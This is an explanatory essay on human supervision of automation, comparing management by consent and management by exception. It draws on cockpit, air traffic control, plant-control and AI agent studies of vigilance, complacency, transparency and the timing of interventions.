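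Hidden side effects also change what consent achieves in the model of the two defaults, where b is the probability that an operator approves a bad proposal that they judge in time. If the fault is invisible, b may be close to 1 however carefully the operator reads. Suppose it is 1 for all 50 bad proposals in the earlier example. Consent would still block 10 of them, but only because the operator never answered. The other 40 would go ahead, and their approvals would look the same in the log as informed ones.

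### Recognising a bad proposal

In the dissertation research, as Olson describes it, pilots whose clearances loaded automatically were less likely to notice an impossible descent, such as a message telling an aircraft at 10,000 feet to descend to 12,000. No part of such an instruction is on a hidden page, and the pilot only has to compare it with the current altitude. These pilots also knew less about the current state of the aircraft. When it unexpectedly climbed, they were slow to respond or responded to the wrong problem, for example by looking for a fault in the autopilot, which was correctly taking the aircraft to the altitude in the clearance.

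Entering an altitude by hand may help keep the pilot informed, because the pilot has to pay attention to the number and may compare it with the current one. If so, automatic loading removes a useful check along with the typing, and pressing an "accept" button is a poor replacement for that check.

An earlier experiment was more favourable to automatic loading. Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, sent pilots clearance changes by voice, text or graphics, and measured whether they detected the unacceptable ones. Both the detection results and the pilots' preferences suggested that automatic programming of the flight management system might be better than manual programming. Pilots also had a lower workload when they saw a new route on the map than when they read or heard it.

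The two results may be compatible. Olson cites a related publication by Hahn and Hansman as evidence that automation can free pilots from the details of controlling the aircraft and give them a better picture of the route and nearby hazards. A pilot with that picture might be quicker to reject a route through a storm but slower to notice that a "descent" would make the aircraft climb. Whether automatic loading makes approval better informed would then depend on which kinds of error are more common and more dangerous.

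Olson also found that high trust in air traffic control contributed to missed conflicts. A pilot who assumes that the controller is right has little reason to question a clearance. Low trust in the automation also contributed, which is more surprising because suspicious pilots might be expected to check more carefully. Perhaps those who distrusted the automation understood it less well, or focused on the wrong indications. Whatever the reason, making pilots warier of automation may not make them better at catching its mistakes.

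Experience did not steadily improve detection either. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in the aircraft were the least likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the data link system. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training but had not gained enough experience to make up for it. This is plausible, but if the finding comes from the same 30 pilots, each experience group must have been small.

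In other cases, the operator can see the proposal but cannot judge whether it is good. Olson cites a study by Layton, Smith and McCoy of pilots using a complex flight-planning aid. When the aid did not account for where hazardous weather was heading, the pilots often followed its risky suggestions. Olson treats this as a limit on their authority, even though they were free to refuse. He expects pilots who cannot assess an action to either accept it blindly or interfere when the automation is right.

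Many cockpit procedures have the other pilot confirm an entry. Olson, citing Mosier and Skitka, reports that the second pilot catches relatively few errors, because both pilots have a similar understanding of the situation and of the automation. If neither knows that a runway change deletes altitude restrictions, the second approval adds little protection. Olson recommends that procedures also draw on people outside the cockpit, such as controllers and airline dispatchers.

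### Showing the consequences

A display could show the hidden part of a proposal. Olson recommends that automation show what it is doing and why, and that it announce future actions, since pilots may not be able to undo them. He recommends using colour, brightness or sound to draw attention to important information, especially when it is on a page the pilot does not have open. He also recommends graphics for information such as the vertical path, because pilots would otherwise have to combine several numbers in their heads.

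In the runway example, the request could read "Change to right-hand runway and delete two altitude restrictions", list the restrictions, and let the pilot accept the new runway without deleting them. The pilot could then check the deletion without having to remember how the software treats runway changes.

Changing a display's format may achieve less than changing its content. Olson and Sarter's experiment examined text and graphic displays, but the dissertation's summary attributes worse detection to conflict type, time pressure and trust, and does not mention display format. Format may still have mattered for particular conflicts. But if a graphic display shows the new runway without the deleted altitudes, it is no more informative than text that gives only the runway's name.

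Software could also look for the conflict. Olson describes the "agenda manager", an experimental system that infers a pilot's goals from what the pilot says and does, compares them with the automation's goals and reports any mismatch. This would help with side effects that the pilot has no reason to check. In 2001 he called the system only partially successful. It also adds a source of error, since it may infer the wrong goal.

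These displays are little use to a pilot who has no time to read them. Olson cites a review by Edland and Svenson, which found that people under time pressure use less information or use it more superficially, give more weight to what they consider most important, and tend to settle on one strategy. In a runway change, a rushed pilot will probably read the runway, which is the most important item, and skip the list of deleted restrictions.

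Something similar may have happened before the 1995 crash near Cali. The crew had accepted an unexpected straight-in approach and was short of time. They were cleared to a beacon called Rozo and entered "R", which the computer matched to a different beacon near Bogotá, about 100 miles away in the opposite direction from the airport. The aircraft began to turn around, and the crew took almost a minute to realise it was going the wrong way. A request to confirm "a turn of nearly 180 degrees" would have stated the consequence in a few words, about as much as such a hurried crew could be expected to read.

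Olson recommends procedures that give pilots enough time to program and monitor the automation. He also wants them to concentrate on finding errors while they are giving instructions, because later monitoring often fails. This is a good argument for consent, since a request for approval comes before the action, when a mistake is still easy to correct. But the request has to arrive early enough for pilots to check it. A crew assigned a new runway 15 minutes before landing has time to check the altitudes, but may approve a last-minute change almost by reflex. Pilots could also learn about side effects in advance by practising prepared scenarios on desktop computers, which Olson suggests because time in a full simulator is scarce and expensive.

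More recent studies of such displays usually use the term transparency for how much an automated system shows about its goals, reasoning and expected results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, includes six studies (35% of those it covered) in which participants responded to the automation's proposals. In one, participants acting as air traffic controllers accepted or rejected advice on keeping aircraft apart. In another, they checked proposals for a drone mission against constraints they had received earlier. This second task resembles the runway problem, where the pilot has to notice that a new plan violates an old restriction.

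*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested whether showing people more of a computer's reasoning helps them decide when to accept its advice. Participants chose between two plans for sending an uncrewed vehicle on a mission. A computer recommended one of them and was right 75% of the time. With low transparency, participants saw how much weight the computer gave each of the vehicles' capabilities, such as fuel consumption. With high transparency, they also saw how it had made its calculations. Some participants were also told how confident the computer was. Showing the calculations made people more accurate in accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, but showing the computer's confidence did not.

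The improvement is probably moderate. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), a study of whether people should be able to choose how much they see, based its sample size on the same team's earlier studies of low and high transparency. Accuracy in those studies differed by 0.43 standard deviations, usually considered a small to medium effect. The 2025 study's first experiment had 73 undergraduates, who each judged 150 missions.

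These experiments support the idea that operators can make better-informed approvals when the request shows more of the reasoning. They are weaker evidence about rare side effects, because the computer was wrong a quarter of the time, which gave participants a constant reason to check its advice, and they knew that their task was to judge it. A pilot changing runways is also flying a descent and talking to controllers, and may have approved hundreds of such changes without a problem. A closer test would give experienced operators a long series of correct proposals, add an unexpected deletion, and compare a display that lists the deletion with one that does not.

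A request can also contain too much. Billings reported experiments in which pilots wanted any information that might be relevant, even if it increased their workload, but he warned that too much could be as bad as too little. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (2026), a conceptual paper, recommends that a display convey the system's knowledge, the reasons behind its advice, its next step and its degree of uncertainty, but also warns that showing everything can increase workload. For the runway change, the next step is the most important of these because it includes the deletion. The case for showing uncertainty is weaker because confidence information did not make people more accurate in the 2024 experiment.

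## When a supervisor should step in

A pilot who approves a runway change without learning what it deletes gains little from attending to the request. Management by exception saves that attention. Most of what a reliable system does is routine, and a person who does not have to deal with it can focus on unusual events, where human judgement is most valuable.

In the 1990s, this argument appealed to people planning the future of air traffic control. Controllers dealt individually with every aircraft in their sector, which limited how much traffic the sector could take. Under proposals known as free flight, pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. The controller would supervise pilots as well as machines, and step in if the airspace became too busy or if the pilots could not resolve a conflict (two aircraft on course to pass too close together).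 Dekker and Woods quote an advocate who wanted to "minimise human control involvement in routine events" and leave controllers free to manage traffic flows, assure safety and deal with anything exceptional.

A later NASA simulation suggests that this can work. *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team in Simulated NextGen* (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, 2013) describes five qualified controllers handling about twice the normal traffic, with peaks of well over 30 aircraft in a sector. Software found the conflicts and sent new routes straight to the aircraft, leaving the controllers only the cases it could not solve within set limits. The controllers met their goals for safety and capacity, some by working actively with the software and others by mostly leaving it alone. None of the runs required controllers to approve every change, so the simulation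 does not show that management by consent would have done worse. However, a controller with 30 aircraft would probably have struggled to keep up with the requests.

### What counts as an exception

Dekker and Woods distinguish anomalies from exceptions, which earlier writing on supervisory control had blurred. An anomaly is process behaviour that departs from a standard or from expectations. An exception is a judgement that whoever is in charge of the process is handling it badly, or soon will be. Two aircraft converging at the same altitude are an anomaly, but the controller may have no reason to step in if both crews know about it and one has started to turn.

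*Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* gives the example of devices that hold a patient's blood pressure at a target. A device may miss the target because of the patient's illness or a technical failure, and a doctor who looks only at the pressure can't tell which. To decide whether to take over, the doctor also has to know how the device is responding and whether a person could do better.

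Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on the Hoogovens steelworks in the Netherlands, where supervisors of newly installed automatic controls were often unsure whether to intervene. They could see little of what the automation was doing, and did not know how a manual correction would interfere with the automation's own. Even when they noticed a problem, they could not tell whether the automation was already correcting it, and they frequently let anomalies escalate.

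People who understand the automation seem to step in less. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of railway signallers using automation in normal service, found that those who intervened rarely differed from those who intervened often more in their understanding of the automation than in their views of its reliability or competence. This fits the steelworks case, but it does not show that the signallers who left the automation alone were right to do so.

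### An aircraft without a radio

Dekker and Woods studied how controllers would recognise and handle exceptions under free flight before free flight existed. They brought together four working controllers with an average of nearly 14 years' experience, an airline pilot, and a dispatcher, who plans and follows flights for an airline. The participants learned the proposed rules from mock pages of future handbooks. They then gathered around a static radar picture and tried to resolve an incident together, marking the aircraft's movements on the picture as they talked. The researchers set no time limit so that the group would explore as many possible developments as it could.

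In the incident, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft began transmitting the radio failure code. Its last reported altitude was about 33,000 feet, but it had just reported starting a climb, and its altitude reporting had now failed. It was heading for its home base, so the crew might continue to their own maintenance facilities, or they might land at the nearest suitable airport.

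The group first tried to predict what the crew would do. One controller expected them to land at the nearest airport. Another expected them to continue to their destination and circle there until their scheduled arrival time, which the pilot thought most crews would not do. Procedures for radio failure existed, but nobody could be sure the crew would follow them. One controller suggested asking the airline whether the engines' power settings indicated a climb, and another objected that this would take too much coordination.

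They then went through four ways to intervene, and found something wrong with each.

| Proposed intervention | The group's objection |
|---|---|
| Take control of all incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart | It would be a "mad scramble", with perhaps twice the spacing needed |
| Let aircraft manoeuvre freely but have them announce each move first | A controller busy with an emergency could not attend to all the messages |
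| Take control only of the aircraft nearest the danger | The aircraft behind them would still move freely, which could make things worse |
| Warn incoming aircraft about the one without a radio | Nobody knew what it was going to do |

One controller then asked whether they had to do anything when so much was unknown. Another said the incoming crews would have a better view of the silent aircraft on their own collision avoidance displays. This offered little reassurance, because the failure might also have affected the silent aircraft's collision avoidance equipment. Through this discussion, the group had given up any control over the situation.

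Dekker and Woods found that the participants had to decide when to intervene, how broadly (how many aircraft to control) and how deeply (how much authority to take from each). They disagreed on all three, partly because each choice constrained the others. An early intervention had to be broad, since nobody knew yet which aircraft the problem would affect, but if they waited, they had to intervene deeply, with detailed instructions that they had time to give to only a few aircraft. The choices also depended on one another in sessions with other incidents, including thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure.

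Having more ways to intervene might have made it easier to decide how deeply to do so. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) lists switching a system off for a while, controlling it in fine detail, and temporarily changing the data or thresholds it uses. A supervisor who has only an off switch must intervene deeply even when a small correction would do. In one situation Dekker and Woods describe, the controllers found it easier to tell aircraft in general where not to go than to tell each one where to go, and thought this would be enough.

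### Too early and too late

Dekker and Woods conclude that management by exception puts the controller in a double bind. Early on, the controller has little evidence to justify restricting anybody, and an unnecessary restriction slows traffic, adds to the controller's work and annoys pilots who cannot see the reason for it. Later the evidence is better, but the controller no longer has the time needed to act on it. They argue that training and experience cannot remove this dilemma.

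A simple calculation shows when the bind is complete. Let q be the probability that the pilots will fail to resolve the problem, L the loss if they do fail, s the share of that loss that stepping in now would prevent, and C the cost of stepping in. Compared with leaving the pilots alone throughout, stepping in now is worthwhile if

qsL > C

When a situation is going wrong, q rises as evidence comes in and s falls as time runs out. Suppose L is 100 and C is 5. Early on, q might be 2% and s 100%, so stepping in would save 2 on average. Near the end, q might be 80% and s 5%, so it would save 4. Both savings are less than C, so stepping in isn't worthwhile at either time. But if q is 20% and s is 60% at some point in between, stepping in then would save 12 on average, which is more than C.

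So the controller is trapped only if no such moment exists, which is most likely when evidence comes slowly and the situation worsens fast. The silent aircraft may have been such a case. Automatic ground collision avoidance is the opposite, because the evidence becomes strong while there is still time to act. Better information makes q clearer sooner, and a quicker way to intervene keeps s high for longer. Dekker and Woods argue convincingly that the bind can occur, but it seems too strong to say that it traps every supervisor who works by exception.

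Experience appears to help drivers. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* compared drivers who had already experienced the limits of a partly automated driving system with drivers who had not. When the system failed at a speed limit sign, the experienced drivers reacted faster, but 15 of the 23 still intervened only after passing the sign. Four of the 15 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and one collided. For the first few moments, it is hard to tell whether a car has failed to slow down or simply hasn't started yet.

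Controllers who have the choice tend to act early. In *Air-Ground Integration Experiment*, DiMeo, Sollenberger and colleagues (2002) report a simulation by the FAA and NASA with 12 controllers and six pilots. Under existing procedures, when controllers resolved a planned conflict by changing an aircraft's altitude, the two aircraft reached the required vertical separation while still 32.5 nautical miles apart on average. When pilots made the altitude change under one version of free flight, the average was 13.4 miles. The minimum was five, so both were safe, but the controllers felt that pilots waited too long and that they themselves could only react. Most of these pilots were played by staff following a script, so their timing is weak evidence of what airline crews would do.

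In that version of free flight, the controllers could cancel a pilot's freedom to manoeuvre and take over. They did so in 12 of 39 planned conflicts (31%), sometimes after a pilot had already begun to turn or change altitude. They also rated their mental and overall workload higher than in any other condition, including one in which they had no power to cancel. They said they had to keep watching conflicts they would normally have resolved early, and to prepare several plans for what the pilots might do. This is a serious objection to the argument for management by exception, because a supervisor who has to keep deciding whether to step in is not free to attend to something else. The power to cancel may not explain all of the difference, though, because pilots also sent controllers fewer messages in the condition without it.

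A smaller FAA simulation, reported in *Effect of Free Flight Conditions on Controller Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness* (Endsley, Mogford and colleagues, 1997), raised a similar worry. It tested ten controllers with the equipment of the time. Seven operational errors occurred when aircraft could change course without announcing it, compared with six in the three other conditions combined. These numbers are too small for a statistical conclusion. The researchers thought controllers' ability to step in promptly "may be somewhat limited" if they only monitored the traffic, but that practice or better displays might compensate.

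### Leaving the decision to an alarm

An alarm could tell the controller when to step in. Dekker and Woods object that this only moves the decision into the machine, where somebody still has to set a threshold. An early alarm flags conflicts that the crews would have resolved, and does so without the controller's knowledge of the situation, while a late one makes the controller take over when the situation is already deteriorating. Control also becomes all or nothing, since the automation is in full charge before the alarm and the controller is in full charge after it.

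A single threshold can be too early in one situation and too late in another, because situations develop at different speeds. Controllers in the FAA and NASA simulation rated the timing of their conflict-warning software as adequate on average, but DiMeo and colleagues report that some found the alerts sometimes too early and sometimes too late.

A supervisor without an alarm still has a threshold for stepping in. In *Human Perceptions of Reliability of Autonomous Drone Systems Under Dynamic Disturbances* (2026), participants watched a drone fly itself through disturbances and could order an emergency landing. The strength of the disturbance affected whether they intervened but did not notably affect how quickly they reacted, which the paper interprets as a sign that people have an implicit threshold of their own. That threshold may shift from one day to the next without anyone knowing, whereas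 engineers can inspect and adjust the threshold in an alarm.

The software in the 2012 NASA simulation used a more promising threshold, based on how drastic the solution was. Cabrall and colleagues explain that the software could act alone if its solution stayed within limits of about 90 seconds of delay, 60 degrees of turn, 2,200 feet of altitude and 200 knots of speed, and that it left anything more drastic to the controller. The display could show a conflict ten minutes before the aircraft would come too close, and the software did not send routine solutions until eight minutes before, so a controller could have two minutes to look at the problem first. Controllers could also block automatic instructions to one aircraft and leave the software in charge of the rest.

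This design addresses much of Dekker and Woods's objection. A difficult case can reach the controller with minutes to spare, and the controller can take over part of the work. But the software depended on accurate data about where each aircraft was and where it was going. It would have had far less data on the silent aircraft, whose altitude was unknown and whose crew's intentions had to be guessed.

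### Finding out whether an intervention was needed

If a controller separates two aircraft ten minutes before they would meet, nobody finds out whether the pilots would have done it themselves. Dekker and Woods suggest that this makes it hard to learn from experience. After a late intervention that feels like a close call, controllers start to act earlier. But they can't tell whether these early interventions were needed, so over time they may go back to acting late, until the next close call. Dekker and Woods base this suggestion on conversations with practitioners, and the study did not measure such a cycle.

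The FAA and NASA simulation gives some idea of what happens without the early interventions. DiMeo and colleagues report that when controllers were barred from cancelling free flight, two pairs of aircraft lost the required separation, and only one was a planned conflict. That pair came within 4.87 miles of each other because a simulation pilot entered a command late. The other pair lost separation because an aircraft descended when it was scripted to stay level. Since there were only two losses, most of the 12 cancellations in the other condition were probably unnecessary, at least with pilots scripted to resolve the conflict. But the controllers saw both losses coming and could do nothing, so a veto would have been useful in those cases.

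Researchers can learn what an intervention changed by replaying the situation without it. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels on four maps. On each map, participants all watched the same recorded run and could step in once, by giving the robot a point to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward from the moment of intervention and compared the area the robot explored with the area it covered when left alone.

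The 11 novices stepped in earliest. The five most experienced participants waited until closer to the point where the robot got stuck, and some said they were giving it time to recover. The robot covered more ground after help from people with moderate or substantial experience, but help from novices made no significant difference. On one map the robot did better alone. The novices were still about as confident as the experts, with average self-ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, respectively.

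The study included only five experts, and its statistical tests appear to treat each person's four missions as independent, which would overstate the certainty of the differences between groups. The study also does not show that waiting is better in general. A robot stuck in a tunnel can wait for help with little harm, but two converging aircraft could collide if the supervisor waits.

Engineers who train robots face a related problem. If a robot's grip starts to slip and a person completes the lift, a training system that receives only the successful result will reinforce the bad grip. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording who was in control at each step, why control changed, and which later results can fairly count for or against an earlier decision. It also warns that if people take over too readily, the robot learns little about the limits of its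 competence. A control centre could keep the same kind of record and replay some of its early interventions in a simulator to estimate how many were needed.

### Automation that reports growing difficulty

Dekker and Woods would replace the single alarm with continuous reports on how hard the automation is working to keep things on target. For example, an autopilot that needs more and more force to hold the wings level could report this well before it reaches its limit. The pilot could then ask about the cause, make a small correction or get ready to take over. They also recommend displays that show what could happen next and make unusual patterns easy to spot. In terms of the calculation above, the supervisor would learn that q was rising while s was still high.

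They did not test this remedy, and it would have helped little in their own incident, because an aircraft with a failed radio cannot report its difficulties. Their evidence for the problem is also limited, since it comes mainly from one exploratory session in which six people discussed an imagined system around a static picture. A group with unlimited time may think of more objections than a controller who has to act within a minute. But the participants were experienced, and a lack of time cannot explain why they failed to agree.

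More recent work supports parts of the remedy. Most participants who supervised the tunnel robot wanted it to ask for help, and Jiang and colleagues found this preference especially strong among novices. These findings are about preferences, though, and people may not perform better with what they prefer.

Small errors can also be a warning sign when the automation reports no difficulty. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studied records of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. In one case, a coding agent looked for a file in the wrong place and later wrongly reported that part of the setup was missing. Across two sets of records, statistical models that included earlier errors predicted later ones better than models that ignored them. The analysis was exploratory, and one set had only 52 errors in the sessions used for testing.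 The researchers used only artificial simulations to examine whether a person should take over after such errors. These simulations assumed that the supervisor sees each error promptly, and the researchers note that delays could let errors accumulate before anyone steps in.

Software can also try to predict when its user will want to step in. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people completing 400 tasks with an AI agent that operates websites. Some rarely intervened. Others stepped in late and finished the task themselves, much like the late, deep interventions in air traffic control. Another group made short corrections earlier and handed control back. The researchers used these records to train models that predict interventions, and users rated agents equipped with the models 36.8% more useful. But the models learned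 when people do step in, which may not be when they should. If users usually notice mistakes too late, a model trained on their behavior would consult them too late.

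## Engagement and vigilance under each arrangement

A person who steps in too late may not have been watching. Billings expected management by consent to prevent this by keeping pilots involved, but a person can be involved in three ways. They can act, for example by pressing a button. They can attend to the evidence for and against what the automation is doing. And they can understand the automation well enough to predict what comes next.

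During an automated lane change, a driver can act, attend or understand without doing all three. Suppose a car on a motorway is ready to overtake a lorry. Under consent, the driver confirms the move by flicking the indicator, and under exception, the car announces the move and the driver can cancel it. A driver who flicks the indicator without checking the mirror has acted without attending. One who sees a motorcycle in the mirror but misjudges how fast it is approaching has attended without understanding. A driver under exception who checks the mirror, correctly judges that the gap is large enough and lets the car proceed has attended and understood without acting.

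Management by consent guarantees only that the operator acts, and only for proposals that go ahead. Management by exception guarantees none of the three. Billings was relying on the operator's act to bring about the other two.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on how automation can add to industrial plant operators' problems, gives a reason for doubt. A classic way to make operators pay attention to a steady process is to have them log its readings, but Bainbridge observed that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Pressing "accept" takes even less thought than copying a number, and the airline pilots who approved clearances containing conflicts show that trained people can accept a proposal without learning what they need to know.

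Wilson and colleagues distinguish a control loop, in which a person can affect what the machine does, from an information loop, which keeps the person aware of what is going on. An approval button puts the driver in the control loop, but whether the driver is also in the information loop depends on where they look before pressing it.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, are more pessimistic. They count accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as out-of-the-loop work, meaning that the person no longer controls the process directly. By their account, approving actions is much the same job as monitoring, because in both the person scans displays, tries to follow what another controller is doing, and agrees or disagrees with it, but doesn't plan or carry out the actions. They expect the same problems from both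 jobs, including missed changes, too much trust in the computer and fading manual skill. This puts consent and exception in one category, which Billings would not have accepted. It probably underrates one advantage of consent, since the person at least knows to look when a request arrives.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals as a watch goes on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s by asking people to watch a pointer step around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. Citing his work, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concludes that monitoring for unlikely faults is humanly impossible and that an alarm has to do it. But somebody has to notice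 when the alarm stops working, and operators will not watch it closely if it has worked well for a long time.

Bainbridge also sees a more serious irony in asking operators to check the work of an automatic controller that engineers installed because it does the job better than they do. If the computer decides faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and even that judgement is doubtful if engineers chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough. She calls the monitor's task "impossible".

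This second argument applies to approval as much as to monitoring. Most drivers can check a proposed lane change because they judge gaps in traffic every day. But an operator approving a plant schedule that a computer worked out from thousands of variables may be able to do little more than confirm that nothing looks odd.

An operator who manages by exception, with no announcements, faces the full vigilance problem because nothing indicates when to look. Requests for consent break up the watch and give the operator something to do. But if 99 requests in 100 are good, the bad one is still a rare signal, and the operator must look for it among requests instead of on a dial. Announcing each action before a veto window gives the same cue as a request, so the only remaining difference is that under consent the automation waits for a response.

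Careful checking also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made the whole system perform worse, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. An approver who checks carefully may therefore get little relief from automation, and much less than one who checks carelessly.

### Steady automation and complacency

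Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that automation can make people worse at noticing its failures. Forty participants completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer, doing a tracking task and managing fuel by hand while automation monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the automation caught stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants for whom the share stayed constant were substantially worse than the others at detecting the malfunctions the automation missed.

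*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of the two experiments in more detail. Twenty-four participants monitored four gauges, which showed 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. When the automation caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed it within four seconds. When the automation missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice the shifted pointer and press the right key.

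The steady automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for half of its group and nine for the other half, while the variable automation switched between these two rates. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the people with variable automation did better in all 11 remaining blocks. After the fourth block, they caught more than 80% of the malfunctions that the automation missed. Detection in the steady group stayed low, with no significant difference between the people whose automation caught 14 malfunctions and those whose automation caught nine. People therefore seem to have relaxed because the automation's performance never changed, even when it was poor.

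The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes to simulate a complete failure. The steady group improved but did not catch up.

Complacency can have very little effect on results while the automation works. Suppose a machine catches 14 of 16 malfunctions and its operator catches only 30% of the rest. Together they catch 14.6 on average. If a second machine catches nine and its operator catches 80% of the rest, they reach the same total. If both machines then stop working and the operators carry on as before, the first operator catches about five malfunctions out of 16 and the second about 13. A manager who looked only at the combined results from normal operation could not foresee this difference.

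"Complacency" may be an unfair word for what the participants did. The researchers had told them to concentrate on tracking and fuel because the monitoring task would be automated, although they also had to supervise the automation. When Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people only the monitoring task, the participants detected malfunctions very efficiently, regardless of how the automation's reliability varied. People with three tasks apparently shifted attention away from the one that seemed to need it least, which is sensible up to a point. The result is also a reason not to take Bainbridge's "impossible" literally, though the automation in these experiments missed at least two malfunctions every ten minutes, while an operator may wait months for a real one.

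These experiments did not compare management by consent with management by exception. The automation acted on its own throughout, and participants had to catch its failures to act. Requiring their approval would not have helped with those failures, because the automation would not have generated an approval request for a fault it had not detected.

Kaber and Endsley mention a real case of this kind, the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 at Detroit. The crew tried to take off with the flaps and slats wrongly set. They had not checked the settings by hand, and the automatic warning that should have alerted them failed. Neither arrangement covers such a case, because consent protects against bad proposals and a veto against bad actions. When the automation does nothing, the operator has to notice the problem unaided. After a long run of sensible requests, the operator might even assume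 that all is well when the automation makes none.

The 1993 result suggests that people need time for monitoring. If supervision competes with two other tasks, designers should expect people to neglect it under either arrangement. Varying the automation's reliability on purpose would be a poor remedy. Bainbridge had already considered artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators alert, and thought it would be a mistake because they would stop trusting the system.

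### Understanding the state of the process

Even an alert operator may be unprepared to take over. Out-of-the-loop performance is the slower or poorer response of people who have to deal with a failure after automation has been doing the work. Bainbridge attributes part of it to what operators keep in mind. Someone who controls a plant by hand remembers predictions and decisions that will be useful later, more than raw readings, and these take time to build up. Manual operators would arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to take over suddenly from automation has had no such preparation.

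Automation can also hide a problem until it is severe. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific that lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot did not realise how serious the failure was until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A request for approval would have revealed the problem only if the autopilot had needed consent for its small corrections, and no crew could approve those one by one.

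In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, and then cope with its failure. The experiment used Endsley's five-level scale, so its conditions included both approval and veto. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept, and Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from active to passive information processing.

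The loss was mainly in understanding. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), which applies the finding to cars, explains that people who only monitor may still perceive individual facts but have a poorer grasp of what the changes mean. They can therefore be paying attention and still not be ready to act.

This experiment included both consent and exception, but its conclusions concern the level of control in general and do not establish that approving kept people better informed than vetoing did. *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a Chinese review of flight deck automation, draws the lesson that a moderate level of automation can make up for the awareness lost under full automation. Both arrangements are moderate on Endsley's scale, so this supports giving people some part in the decision but does not show whether they should approve or veto.

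Kaber and Endsley's own experiment is less encouraging about consent. Thirty students had to select and eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen, and there were more boxes than anyone could handle. The experiment compared the ten levels of Kaber and Endsley's scale, in which level 6 is consent and no level is a time-limited veto. Students dealt with the most boxes when they worked out the strategy themselves and the computer helped to carry it out. Sharing the choice of plan with the computer, as at level 6, made no significant difference compared with leaving it entirely to either one.

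The experiment also interrupted the automation three times per trial, leaving the students in manual control for a minute each time. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that people recovered less well from these failures when the automation had been carrying out the task. Under both arrangements the machine carries out the task, so neither the person who approves its actions nor the person who can veto them practises the skill they will need if it stops.

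Operators can also get practice outside the approval step. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time in a simulator if that was impractical. The other experiment in the 1992 report gives this some support. Participants alternated between ten minutes of manual work and ten minutes with one task automated, and showed no significant loss of performance when they returned to manual control. Automating one task also improved performance on some of the others, though the benefit faded with practice. With only six participants in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest loss, and participants were out of the loop for only ten minutes at a time.

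In the same experiment, people supervised the automation loosely even over such short periods. The automation occasionally made small deviations, such as letting a target drift, and participants later reported 50% of those in tracking, 40% in system monitoring and 25% in fuel management. They may have noticed some of the others but forgotten them, since the researchers did not ask after every block.

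### Active work, passive work and the final decision

Arguments about consent and exception often cite studies of active and passive work, most of which don't compare those two arrangements. In 2001, Metzger and Parasuraman had 18 air traffic controllers handle moderate and heavy traffic in a simulation of free flight. They either controlled the aircraft actively or monitored them while the pilots kept their own separation. Passive monitoring and heavy traffic each made the controllers worse at detecting conflicts.

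This is good evidence that a controller who has stopped giving instructions will notice trouble less well, which is a serious problem for management by exception, where the supervisor only has the power to step in. It is weaker evidence about management by consent. A controller who approves a computer's instructions is not controlling traffic in the old way either, because the computer has worked them out. But nobody in the experiment approved or vetoed actions one at a time, so it cannot show how active or passive an approver would be.

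*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) comes closer to isolating the final decision. In a simulated weapons task, a computer found and identified the target. In one condition the computer also released the weapon, and in another the pilot controlled the release. Throughout, the pilots did tracking and monitoring tasks by hand. They responded faster on the monitoring task when they controlled the release than when the computer did.

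So leaving pilots one decision seems to have kept them more alert to something other than that decision, as Billings would have predicted. This result is perhaps the best support for him among these experiments. But the experiment compared this arrangement with full automation, not with a veto. Pilots who had five seconds to stop each release might have stayed just as alert. The faster responses also do not show that pilots judged the targets any better.

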